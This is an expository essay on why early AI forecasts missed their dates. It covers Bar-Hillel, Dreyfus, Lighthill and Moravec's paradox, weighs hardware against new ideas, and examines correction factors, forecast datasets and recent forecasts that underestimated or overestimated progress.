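A program translating this into French has to choose between *stylo*, a pen for writing, and *parc*, a playpen. Grammar doesn't help, since both are nouns. A program that always picks the more common meaning chooses *stylo*, which is wrong here. A better program might use the nearby word "toy" to choose *parc*. But if the sentence is "The pen was in the box", *stylo* is the natural choice, even though the surrounding words are the same.

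Readers understand both sentences because they know that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A programmer could add that fact, but other sentences would require other facts. Bar-Hillel thought a translating machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, and he dismissed the idea of supplying one as fantasy. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out what "pen" meant here.

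Bar-Hillel's diagnosis held up well. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled funding for the research. Michie, who was on the optimists' side, called language interpretation "the graveyard" of many well-financed projects. He repeated a similar puzzle from Terry Winograd of MIT, in which councilmen refused some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated revolution. The grammar is the same in both versions, so working out who "they" are takes knowledge of politics. Michie concluded that translation programs needed knowledge, but Bar-Hillel had thought that nobody could supply enough of it.

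Bar-Hillel was wrong about that. Language models of 2025 and 2026 translate the pen sentence correctly. Linguists have quoted it for sixty years, so it could have been in the training data, and new puzzles are a fairer test. By about 2020 the best models answered roughly nine in ten puzzles of Winograd's kind correctly. They got enough information about toy boxes and councilmen from training on huge amounts of text, rather than from an encyclopaedia written for them, and Bar-Hillel didn't consider that method. His caution about quality still has some force, because publishers and law firms usually have a person check machine translations.

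### Two readings of Dreyfus

In December 1965, fifteen months after the Delphi study, RAND issued *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He saw the field repeating a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He argued that people recognise objects by unconscious processes and use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and that the programs of the day did neither.

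Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and think he was often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected to disagree, because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, which didn't seem a promising background for a critic of computing. After reading the report, Muehlhauser judged it largely correct.

Muehlhauser got the impression from *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, that most AI researchers at the time thought Dreyfus argued badly and knew little about their work. Dreyfus was wrong to distrust heuristics, which were about to do well in chemistry. In 1967 he also lost to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program, which was embarrassing because he had mocked chess programs. But the loss doesn't refute much, since he had been describing the programs of 1965, and it took another thirty years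 for a computer to beat the world champion.

Muehlhauser is more critical of the researchers than of Dreyfus. He found that they rarely responded to Dreyfus's report, and that when they did, they often misstated its claims in ways anyone could detect by checking the original. Crevier, another historian, thought a politer report might have done some good much earlier.

The two readings differ most over what Dreyfus thought computers could never do. He wrote that researchers could at the time do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that in the long run they should think about "non-digital automata". Taken literally, this was wrong. Armstrong and colleagues cited chess, rough translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against him in 2014. The language models of 2026 are stronger evidence, since they handle ambiguity and context on digital hardware.

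Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by saying that the report uses "digital computer" as sloppy shorthand for a computer that follows hand-written symbolic rules. On that reading, the success of neural networks supports Dreyfus, because researchers did have to give up the old approach. The defence works for many passages but is hard to apply to this one. If Dreyfus objected only to how people programmed digital machines, he had no reason to recommend machines that weren't digital.

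### Lighthill and the explosion of possibilities

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, so it asked James Lighthill, who held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge, for an outside opinion. In Lighthill (1973), *Artificial Intelligence*, he approved of automating particular jobs and of using computers to study the brain. He doubted the value of the work that was supposed to connect the two, which was mainly about general-purpose robots.

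He attributed the field's disappointments mainly to the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten choices at every step has a hundred possible paths after two steps and ten billion after ten. A method that works on a small demonstration can therefore become useless on a slightly larger problem.

Michie agreed about the danger and called the explosion the researcher's "natural enemy", but he disagreed about whether researchers could overcome it. In one of his examples, chemists know the formula of a compound but not how its atoms are joined, and there are 14,715,813 possible arrangements. DENDRAL's stored knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement cut these to 1,284,792. A second measurement, which counts one kind of atomic group, left only one.

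The example shows that knowledge can control the combinatorial explosion, but only in a field where chemists had already worked out the rules. Lighthill could accept it without changing his mind about general-purpose machines. He looked 25 years ahead, and in the late 1990s the successes were mostly specialised, like Deep Blue. His doubts about general-purpose programs look much worse in 2026, when a single language model can translate, write software and discuss chemistry, though his doubts about general-purpose robots have held up better.

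A sceptical report can help make its own forecast come true if it leads to funding cuts. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI in all but two universities. But Nils Nilsson, a historian of the field, describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years, with plenty of money from government and industry. General-purpose machines did not arrive then either, so Lighthill's report can't have caused most of the delay.

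### Is it enough to keep saying no?

Dreyfus's record prompted an argument among readers of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis. One commenter compared him to a stopped clock. If three-quarters of the items in a set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is right 75 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Someone who answers "no" to every forecast about AI may have a good record for the same reason.

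Someone who had answered "not by that date" to each of the ten forecasts by Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky would have been right every time. Someone who had answered "never" would already have been wrong about chess, and about the theorem if the Robbins proof counts. A forecast of "never" can always be disproved later by a single machine. "Not by that date" is safer, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know when to expect the machine.

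The reply in the same discussion was that Dreyfus had given correct reasons as well as a correct answer. This is a good defence of his claims about methods, because someone who was right only by luck wouldn't have explained why the optimists' forecasts were too early. It doesn't support his claims about what was impossible, because his reasons for those were no better than his conclusion.

### Whom could a reader in 1965 have believed?

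Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good grounds to find Dreyfus implausible. He was an outsider with no record in the subject, he contradicted the experts, and outsiders who do that are usually wrong. In his favour, he knew the research well and made testable claims. Armstrong and colleagues regard these as weak signs, and take his partial success as a warning that an outsider's predictions are very hard to judge.

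The choice was easier than that suggests, because readers didn't have to pick between Dreyfus and the whole of AI. Shannon was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky, and his doubts had been in print for years. Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and had little to gain by saying it would fail. Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast had two years left, and no chess program was anywhere near the world champion's level.

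Muehlhauser guesses that he might have accepted the optimists' views if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his views would probably have been close to Shannon's and Pierce's. He admits that hindsight may have influenced that guess. A reader in 1965 had more reason to trust experts than a reader today, since researchers had not yet done the main studies of how badly experts forecast.

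Claims that machines could never do something were easier to judge. Anyone who said that no machine could understand a sentence or recognise a face had to explain how the brain does it, and a reader who knew nothing about programming could ask for that explanation.

Dates were the hardest part to forecast, because neither side had a sound way to predict them. As late as 1973, Michie wrote that forecasters lacked any "objective basis" for predicting the rate of progress. A reader who trusted Shannon would have been right to doubt Simon's dates of 1967 and 1980, but Shannon's "a long way in the future" could have meant 2000 or 2100.

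## Why did machine intelligence take longer than its founders expected?

The universal machine gave the optimists a good argument that a thinking machine was possible, but no indication of when one would be built. Shannon cautioned in 1961 that imitating a brain may be very slow and requires an exact description of the brain. These two provisos, which Muehlhauser quotes, help explain why machine intelligence took so long.

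A universal machine is slow because it has to look up every step of the machine it imitates. Imitating a brain is even slower because huge numbers of brain cells work at once, while a computer of 1961 did one small operation at a time. If the brain has ten billion nerve cells, as Shannon believed, and each changes state a hundred times a second, a computer that can work out 100,000 changes a second would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to imitate one second of thought.

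Shannon thought the second proviso was more important. Nobody knew the brain's wiring in detail, or even how its individual parts worked. His proviso also applies to programs that don't copy the brain, such as chess programs, because a programmer still has to describe exactly what the computer should do. Chess has exact rules, but nobody had comparable rules for understanding a sentence.

The organisers of the Dartmouth meeting knew they needed exact descriptions of intelligence, since their proposal starts from the conjecture that people can write them. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers were confident because they had often taken a complicated problem, built a simple model of it and improved the model until it was useful. The organisers understood language informally and could formalise a little of it, so they assumed they could formalise the rest.

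Even Shannon didn't always apply his own provisos. In the same year as the panel, he confidently expected a laboratory to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). The forecast is too loosely worded to score exactly, but no laboratory had anything like that by 1976.

### What people find hard

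The founders also had to guess which tasks would be hardest for machines, and they mostly judged by how hard people find them. Armstrong and colleagues think this was a natural assumption in 1955. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, and nobody had a reason to suspect that working out the grammar of an English sentence would be much harder.

In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox, and Marvin Minsky put it more briefly as "easy things are hard".

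Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He estimated that the brain's machinery for sensing and moving evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Perception feels easy because people are so good at it. Good's argument about the lizard started from a similar idea, but he still wasn't cautious about predicting dates.

Shannon's second proviso suggests another explanation. People learn algebra from written rules, which a programmer can copy, but nobody learns to see or to hold a pencil that way. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares programming a robot to telling someone how to play the violin. Even with an expert's instructions, the pupil still has to practise.

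Herbert Simon dismissed this class of problem. According to Mitchell, Simon said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother. Researchers then needed decades to make computers recognise faces well.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need to measure how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for machines. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. This leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which seem to confirm the paradox.

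Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict what machines will do next. The founders were still wrong to judge difficulty by human effort, which misled them about sight, speech and movement. Narayanan himself distinguishes closed domains, such as chess, which have complete rules, from open ones, such as law, which need common sense. This distinction fits the early successes well, because draughts, chess and formal logic are all closed.

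### From a small problem to a large one

Working programs encouraged people to assume that any success with a simple system was a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy, and Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

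One example, described in American Scientist, is Baseball, a program that Bert Green and three colleagues at MIT wrote in about 1960. It could answer the question "Who did the Red Sox lose to on July 5, 1960?" but not "Which team won the most games?", and it covered only one season. To extend it by the same method, programmers would have had to write new rules for each kind of question and each subject, even though the program had looked like a first step towards a machine that could answer any question in English.

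Chess shows how severe Lighthill's combinatorial explosion can be. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks four moves ahead, two for each side, has about 35<sup>4</sup> lines of play to check. The table compares an imaginary computer that checks 1,000 lines a second with one that checks 200 million, roughly Deep Blue's speed.

| Moves ahead | Lines of play | At 1,000 a second | At 200 million a second |
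|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 21 days | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 71 years | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 87,000 years | 160 days |

A computer has to be 35 times faster to look one move further in the same time. Making it a thousand times faster therefore gains less than two moves.

A better algorithm can help much more than a faster computer. Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the early years of chess programming, lets a program stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. If the program always considers the best moves first, a ten-move search shrinks from 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> lines to about 105 million, which takes half a second at the higher speed. Real programs don't order their moves perfectly, but they still save an enormous amount of work. However, the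 method needs a list of legal moves and a way to score the result, and nobody could supply either for most everyday problems.

The computer designer Danny Hillis first saw MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, in his first year as a student. It was expanding very fast, and general intelligence seemed close. Within a few years he was doing graduate work there himself, and the mood had changed. He recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

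### How small were the computers?

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory. That is about nine kilobytes, enough for three or four typed pages. Turing assumed 10<sup>9</sup> bits for the imitation game. The 405 billion adjustable numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models tested in San Diego, usually take up 16 bits each:

$$405 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}$$

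That is about 6,500 times Turing's figure and 88 million times the memory of the IBM 701, which could have held 4,608 of the model's numbers with no program stored. Much smaller models can hold a conversation, so the game requires less memory than this comparison suggests. But even a model a thousand times smaller would need 88,000 times the 701's memory.

Anyone who expected to build intelligence on machines of that size was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted. Armstrong and colleagues say this assumption was not obviously right or wrong at the time. Nobody knew how much processing thought requires, and arithmetic, which had seemed to need a clever person, had turned out to need very little processing.

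### "You want the Einsteins first"

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between problems that people can solve by steady effort and problems that need new insight. Managers can often predict the results of steady effort quite well. The falling cost of computing is the best example, because the work of many engineers in many fields averages out to a fairly regular trend. Insight is much harder to predict. Nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, however many people work on it.

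Suppose a project needs three discoveries, one after another, and each year researchers have a 10 per cent chance of making the next one. The wait will average 30 years, but about four times in five it will be anywhere from 12 to 52 years. Simon and Newell faced more uncertainty than this, because they didn't know how many discoveries they needed.

At first, most researchers thought that finding out how people think was a minor problem that would take a matter of years, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1977 John McCarthy described the difficulty better when he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that machine intelligence would take five to 500 years.

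### Writing the rules or learning them

Most of the best-known early programs, such as the Logic Theorist, followed rules that people had written. Turing had considered this approach in his 1950 paper and found it slow. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if they threw nothing away.

Turing wanted a faster method and suggested a "child machine". Programmers would write a fairly simple program that could learn, then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

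In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated a simple learning machine, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added up the results and output "yes" if the total was above a threshold. When it wrongly output "no", it raised the weights of the inputs that were switched on, and when it wrongly output "yes", it lowered them. It could learn to tell patterns apart without anyone describing the difference between them. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.

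A single perceptron can't even learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of two lamps is on. When both lamps are off, the weighted total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so the threshold can't be below 0. Either lamp alone should produce a "yes", so each weight must be above the threshold. Because the threshold isn't negative, the sum of the two weights is also above it, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both lamps are on.

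Minsky had worked with neural networks himself. In a 1969 book, he and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. A network with several layers can solve the lamp problem, but a practical method of training the inner layers became widely known only in the 1980s. Language models are multilayer networks too, with far more layers and weights.

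Machine translation shows how learning got round Shannon's second proviso. American Scientist describes a program that Yorick Wilks wrote at Stanford in the early 1970s to imitate some of a human translator's mental steps. It never got beyond a prototype. Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM later ignored grammar and meaning, and counted which words tended to appear together in documents that existed in two languages. When a French sentence contains *chat*, the English version usually contains "cat", so a program can match the two words without a dictionary. Nobody had written an exact description of French, but the documents implicitly contained enough of one.

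Engineers have made the same change in robotics. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a single trained network for balance and movement replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Machines therefore reached different goals by different methods. Deep Blue won at chess mostly by search. The founders had expected search to matter, but they had hoped for a more selective kind. Machines learned to converse by training on examples, which is closer to what Turing and Rosenblatt had in mind.

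### Was the hardware simply too slow?

A simpler explanation is that researchers had the right ideas early and had to wait for faster computers. Narayanan's account gives this some support. He writes that the scientific ideas behind deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, were largely established in the 1980s. Computers became much better at recognising objects in about 2012, after researchers had begun using graphics chips to train these networks.

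A lack of computing power doesn't explain why hand-written rules fell short. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, researchers would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain. A 1984 Fortune article reported that Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank thought the commercial AI systems of the day relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques. Cheaper computing had made those techniques practical for narrow jobs. Computers have become vastly faster since then, but nobody has written a set of rules that can converse as well as a language model.

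The contributions of better ideas and better hardware are harder to separate for programs that learn. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown point out that gains from the two multiply. If computers become 100 times more powerful and a better method needs a tenth of the computing, the combined gain is 1,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared two designs for language models. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one piece at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare all the pieces with one another at once. In small experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to match the transformer. They estimate that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023. The last figure is a long extrapolation,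 because their largest transformer had only 29 million adjustable numbers.

If the estimates are roughly right, a valuable idea can look unimpressive on a small computer. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1970 might have tried it, seen little benefit and given it up. Slow hardware would then have delayed the ideas too.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the 352-fold increase needed to close the gap takes a little over four years. Without the transformer, LSTMs might have reached the same level about four years later, or somewhat more because their disadvantage grows with scale. That delay is short compared with the decades by which the founders were wrong, which favours the hardware explanation. But LSTMs were already networks that learned from examples, so the comparison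 leaves out the most important change of method, which was the move to such networks.

Two experiments would help to settle the question. In one, researchers would train a modern design with only the computing power and text that a laboratory could have had in 1985. If the resulting model was much better than the programs of that year, missing ideas had held the field back. In the other, they would run 1985 methods with the computers and text of 2026. If the old methods came close to a modern model, slow hardware or a shortage of text had held the field back, and researchers could vary the two separately to find out which.

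Robots already provide a test of this last kind. In September 2026 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56 per cent of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained the same way but without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Physical Intelligence got a similar result with tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. Its robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, while a version that had not first trained on a large amount of robot data never succeeded. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that robots in 2026 have too few examples to learn from, and that faster chips alone would not make up for the shortage.

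Slow hardware probably explains most of the delay in chess, where researchers had a workable method early on. It explains only part of the delay in conversation. Nobody could have run a language model on an IBM 701, but researchers with a much faster machine would still have needed training text and a way to learn from it.

### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years later

Mitchell's 2021 paper lists four mistakes that she thinks lead to overconfident forecasts about AI. Later events have supported some of her points better than others.

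The first is the first-step fallacy. One of her examples was the claim that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a "step toward general intelligence". That example has aged badly, because larger models of the same kind went on to pass for human in conversation and to write software. It is still a mistake to assume that every impressive program is such a step. Deep Blue, for instance, didn't lead to a machine that could hold a conversation. But some programs are, and it is hard to know which ones at the time.

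The second fallacy she describes is assuming that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. In 2021 she listed conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines. Her paper began with the failed promise of self-driving cars by 2020. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that self-driving cars were coming into widespread use and that other robots were delivering food and inspecting pipes.

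Robots can now sprint as well. At a competition in Beijing in 2026, one ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) gives the time as 8.64 seconds, while Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) gives it as 8.86.

Moravec's paradox now applies mainly to handling objects. Rivière and Denain assessed six household tasks, including cooking and taking out the rubbish, and rated none of them above "validated in lab". They explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. Progress is fastest when the objects are all alike. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a French company's claim that its robot folded towels for 18 hours with a 99.5 per cent success rate, at 68 per cent of a human worker's pace.

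The third fallacy is to assume that a program can do what its name suggests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers made this mistake when they gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood something. Newell and Simon had called one of their programs the General Problem Solver, though it mostly solved puzzles and small problems in logic. The warning still applies to AI companies that sell a "thinking" mode, even though their models can do far more than the programs McDermott had in mind.

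The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Language models are evidence against her view, since they learned to converse and solve problems mostly from text. Her point holds better for physical skills. Physical Intelligence notes that nobody posts instructions on the web for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because people already know how to do it but can't explain how.

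## Can the errors of the 1950s and 1960s be used to correct forecasts made now?

Most of the early dates passed before the machines arrived, and some of the machines still haven't arrived. It is natural to conclude that people who forecast thinking machines are too optimistic, and that readers should push today's dates back. To test that idea, someone has to say how far. The simplest rule multiplies every forecast wait by a fixed factor, k:

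$$\text{corrected year} = \text{year of the forecast} + k \times (\text{year named} - \text{year of the forecast})$$

The factor is the delay ratio from an earlier forecast. Simon and Newell's chess forecast gives a factor of 4, and Turing's forecast for the imitation game gives 1.5. The table applies both factors to seven forecasts of events that have since happened. The last three forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, which Alexander graded milestone by milestone in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

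| Forecast | Made | Year named | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 4 | Actual year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: computers with a billion bits | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | 2150 | 2001 |
| Turing: 70 per cent mark in the imitation game | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | 2150 | 2025 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1972 | 1997 | 1997 |
| Clarke: beginnings of human-level abilities | 1986 | 2019 | 2036 | 2118 | 2023 |
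| Researchers: high-school history essay | 2016 | 2023 | 2027 | 2044 | 2023 |
| Researchers: simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2026 | 2031 | 2056 | 2021 |
| Researchers: high-school history essay | 2022 | 2025 | 2027 | 2034 | 2023 |

Each correction factor fits only the forecast it came from. The original dates were off by about 10 years on average. Multiplying the forecast periods by 1.5 raises the average error to 11 years, and multiplying them by 4 raises it to 62, mainly because Turing's 50 years become 200.

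This comparison favors the original dates because it leaves out events that haven't happened, many of which are already overdue. A factor of 4 would move Simon's date for a machine that can do any work a man can do from 1980 to 2040, and Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine from 2000 to 2105. Nobody can say yet that the new dates are wrong. The rule does badly on the forecasts people can check, and they can't yet check it on general machine intelligence, where they most want to use it.

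### Ninety-five dated forecasts

A large collection of forecasts might be a better basis for a correction than a single one. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the online literature on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of them with dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala turned each dated prediction into a single best estimate and published an analysis in 2012, which Armstrong and colleagues summarised in 2014.

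The predicted dates varied widely. Even excluding those beyond 2100, their standard deviation was 26 years, so a typical forecast was a couple of decades from the average. No fixed correction can remove this spread. Shifting every date by the same number of years leaves it unchanged. Lengthening the time between each forecast and its predicted date by the same factor increases it, so for forecasts made in the same year, a factor of 4 turns a 26-year spread into 104 years.

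Over a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Charles Platt noticed a similar pattern, now known as "Platt's law", in which transformative AI is always about 30 years away. Alexander explains that 30 years is soon enough to interest an audience, but long enough that the forecaster will probably have retired by then. He found a weaker version of this pattern in the two surveys. The typical date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had predicted the same wait both times.

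Forecasters who keep predicting the same wait aren't necessarily guessing. Someone who thinks machine intelligence has a 3.5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year should think it has about an even chance of arriving within 20 years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, the same person can reasonably say 20 years again.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", Kevin Kelly's 2007 suggestion that people forecast AI just in time to save them from death. If so, older people would forecast shorter waits. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of this, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later reported a correlation of −0.017 between age and forecast wait, which is practically zero.

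### The experts who weren't experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result was that experts and non-experts gave much the same forecasts, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from a mistake. The public spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster reached the date, with "expert authority" as one possible answer, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 forecasts labelled "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'.

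Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecasters' occupation. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, 54 per cent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the forecasts in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but they clearly differ. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds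 that the most optimistic AGI researchers predicted AI about five years sooner than the most optimistic of the other AI researchers, and that the gap between the least optimistic was at least sixty years. These differences don't show which group is more accurate.

The collection's 95 predictions are also a small part of the total, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an estimate that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI existed by 2018. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and forecasts that weren't about general AI, added a few that were missing, and ended up with 65. Only six were from before 1980. All six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. That fits the usual picture of early optimism, but six self-selected forecasts are weaker evidence than the 1972 survey, whose median was 50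 years.

People who volunteer forecasts also seem to name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts made seven comparisons and put the difference at roughly a decade. About half showed no real difference, and in the others the survey date was up to 23 years later.

### Why failures look so optimistic

Armstrong and Sotala noticed that forecasts whose dates had passed looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that the newer ones were probably just as unreliable. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is mistaken, because forecasts with short timelines are the first to fail.

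Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed. Three of these were for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30, so they average under 17 years, while all nine average 20. Forecasters were equally cautious in all three years, but anyone who studied only the failures would think they expected AI sooner than they did.

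The same bias affects any correction factor calculated from the early forecasts today. A 1965 forecast for 2100 can't have failed by 2026, so it can't affect the average.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Many recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, whereas the early ones overestimated it, so AI forecasters are not always too optimistic.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, arranged a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They thought a score above 20 per cent on MATH by June 2022 extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. A year after the contest, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear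 weapons in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the answers to the tournament's first 38 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers forecasts of how long a software task the best model completes 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The evaluation organisation METR publishes that figure.

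| Forecasters | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind superforecasters | 2021 | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% |
| Hypermind superforecasters | 2021 | 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | 68% |
| AI researchers | mid-2022 | 4 to 10 years for five language and coding milestones | about three months |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result at the maths olympiad | July 2025 |
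| Tournament specialists | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same result | July 2025 |
| Expert panel, median | late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Expert panel, median | April–May 2026 | tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result led the Forecasting Research Institute to say that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, since the panel had not expected a score of 33 per cent until the end of 2030. A reader of the post replied that the test then had 15 problems, and that the new model, GPT-5.2, solved five, while earlier models had already solved three between them. On that view, the jump was real but smaller than it looks.

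Similar caution applies to the olympiad medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the winning models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the models failed to solve the sixth. With a harder set, the medal might have come a year later, which would still have been much sooner than the superforecasters expected.

The surveys that Alexander graded are the clearest evidence against a permanent correction. In 2016 the researchers were too early on six milestones and too late on six. In 2022 a mostly new group answered the same questions, and nine milestones came sooner than they expected and none later. Some had already happened when the researchers gave their dates. Correcting the 2022 survey for the errors of 1957 would have made all nine forecasts worse by moving their dates later.

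### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It estimates that progress ran at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace when each category has equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, but the group trusts this figure less because nearly half of those predictions are about computing power.

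A pace of 65 per cent corresponds to a delay ratio of about 1.5. At that pace, the scenario's year of rapid change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The grading itself suggests mid-2028 to mid-2030, because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly.

The predictions behind this single figure varied in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, was forecast to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The company reached its forecast valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. The length of coding task that AI models could manage grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error, or 104 per cent of the slower pace given by the forecasting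 model behind the graph.

The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, although they published the spreadsheet. The grades also cover only the least dramatic part of the scenario. If AI started to speed up its own development as the scenario describes, an average pace from 2025 would be a poor guide to 2028.

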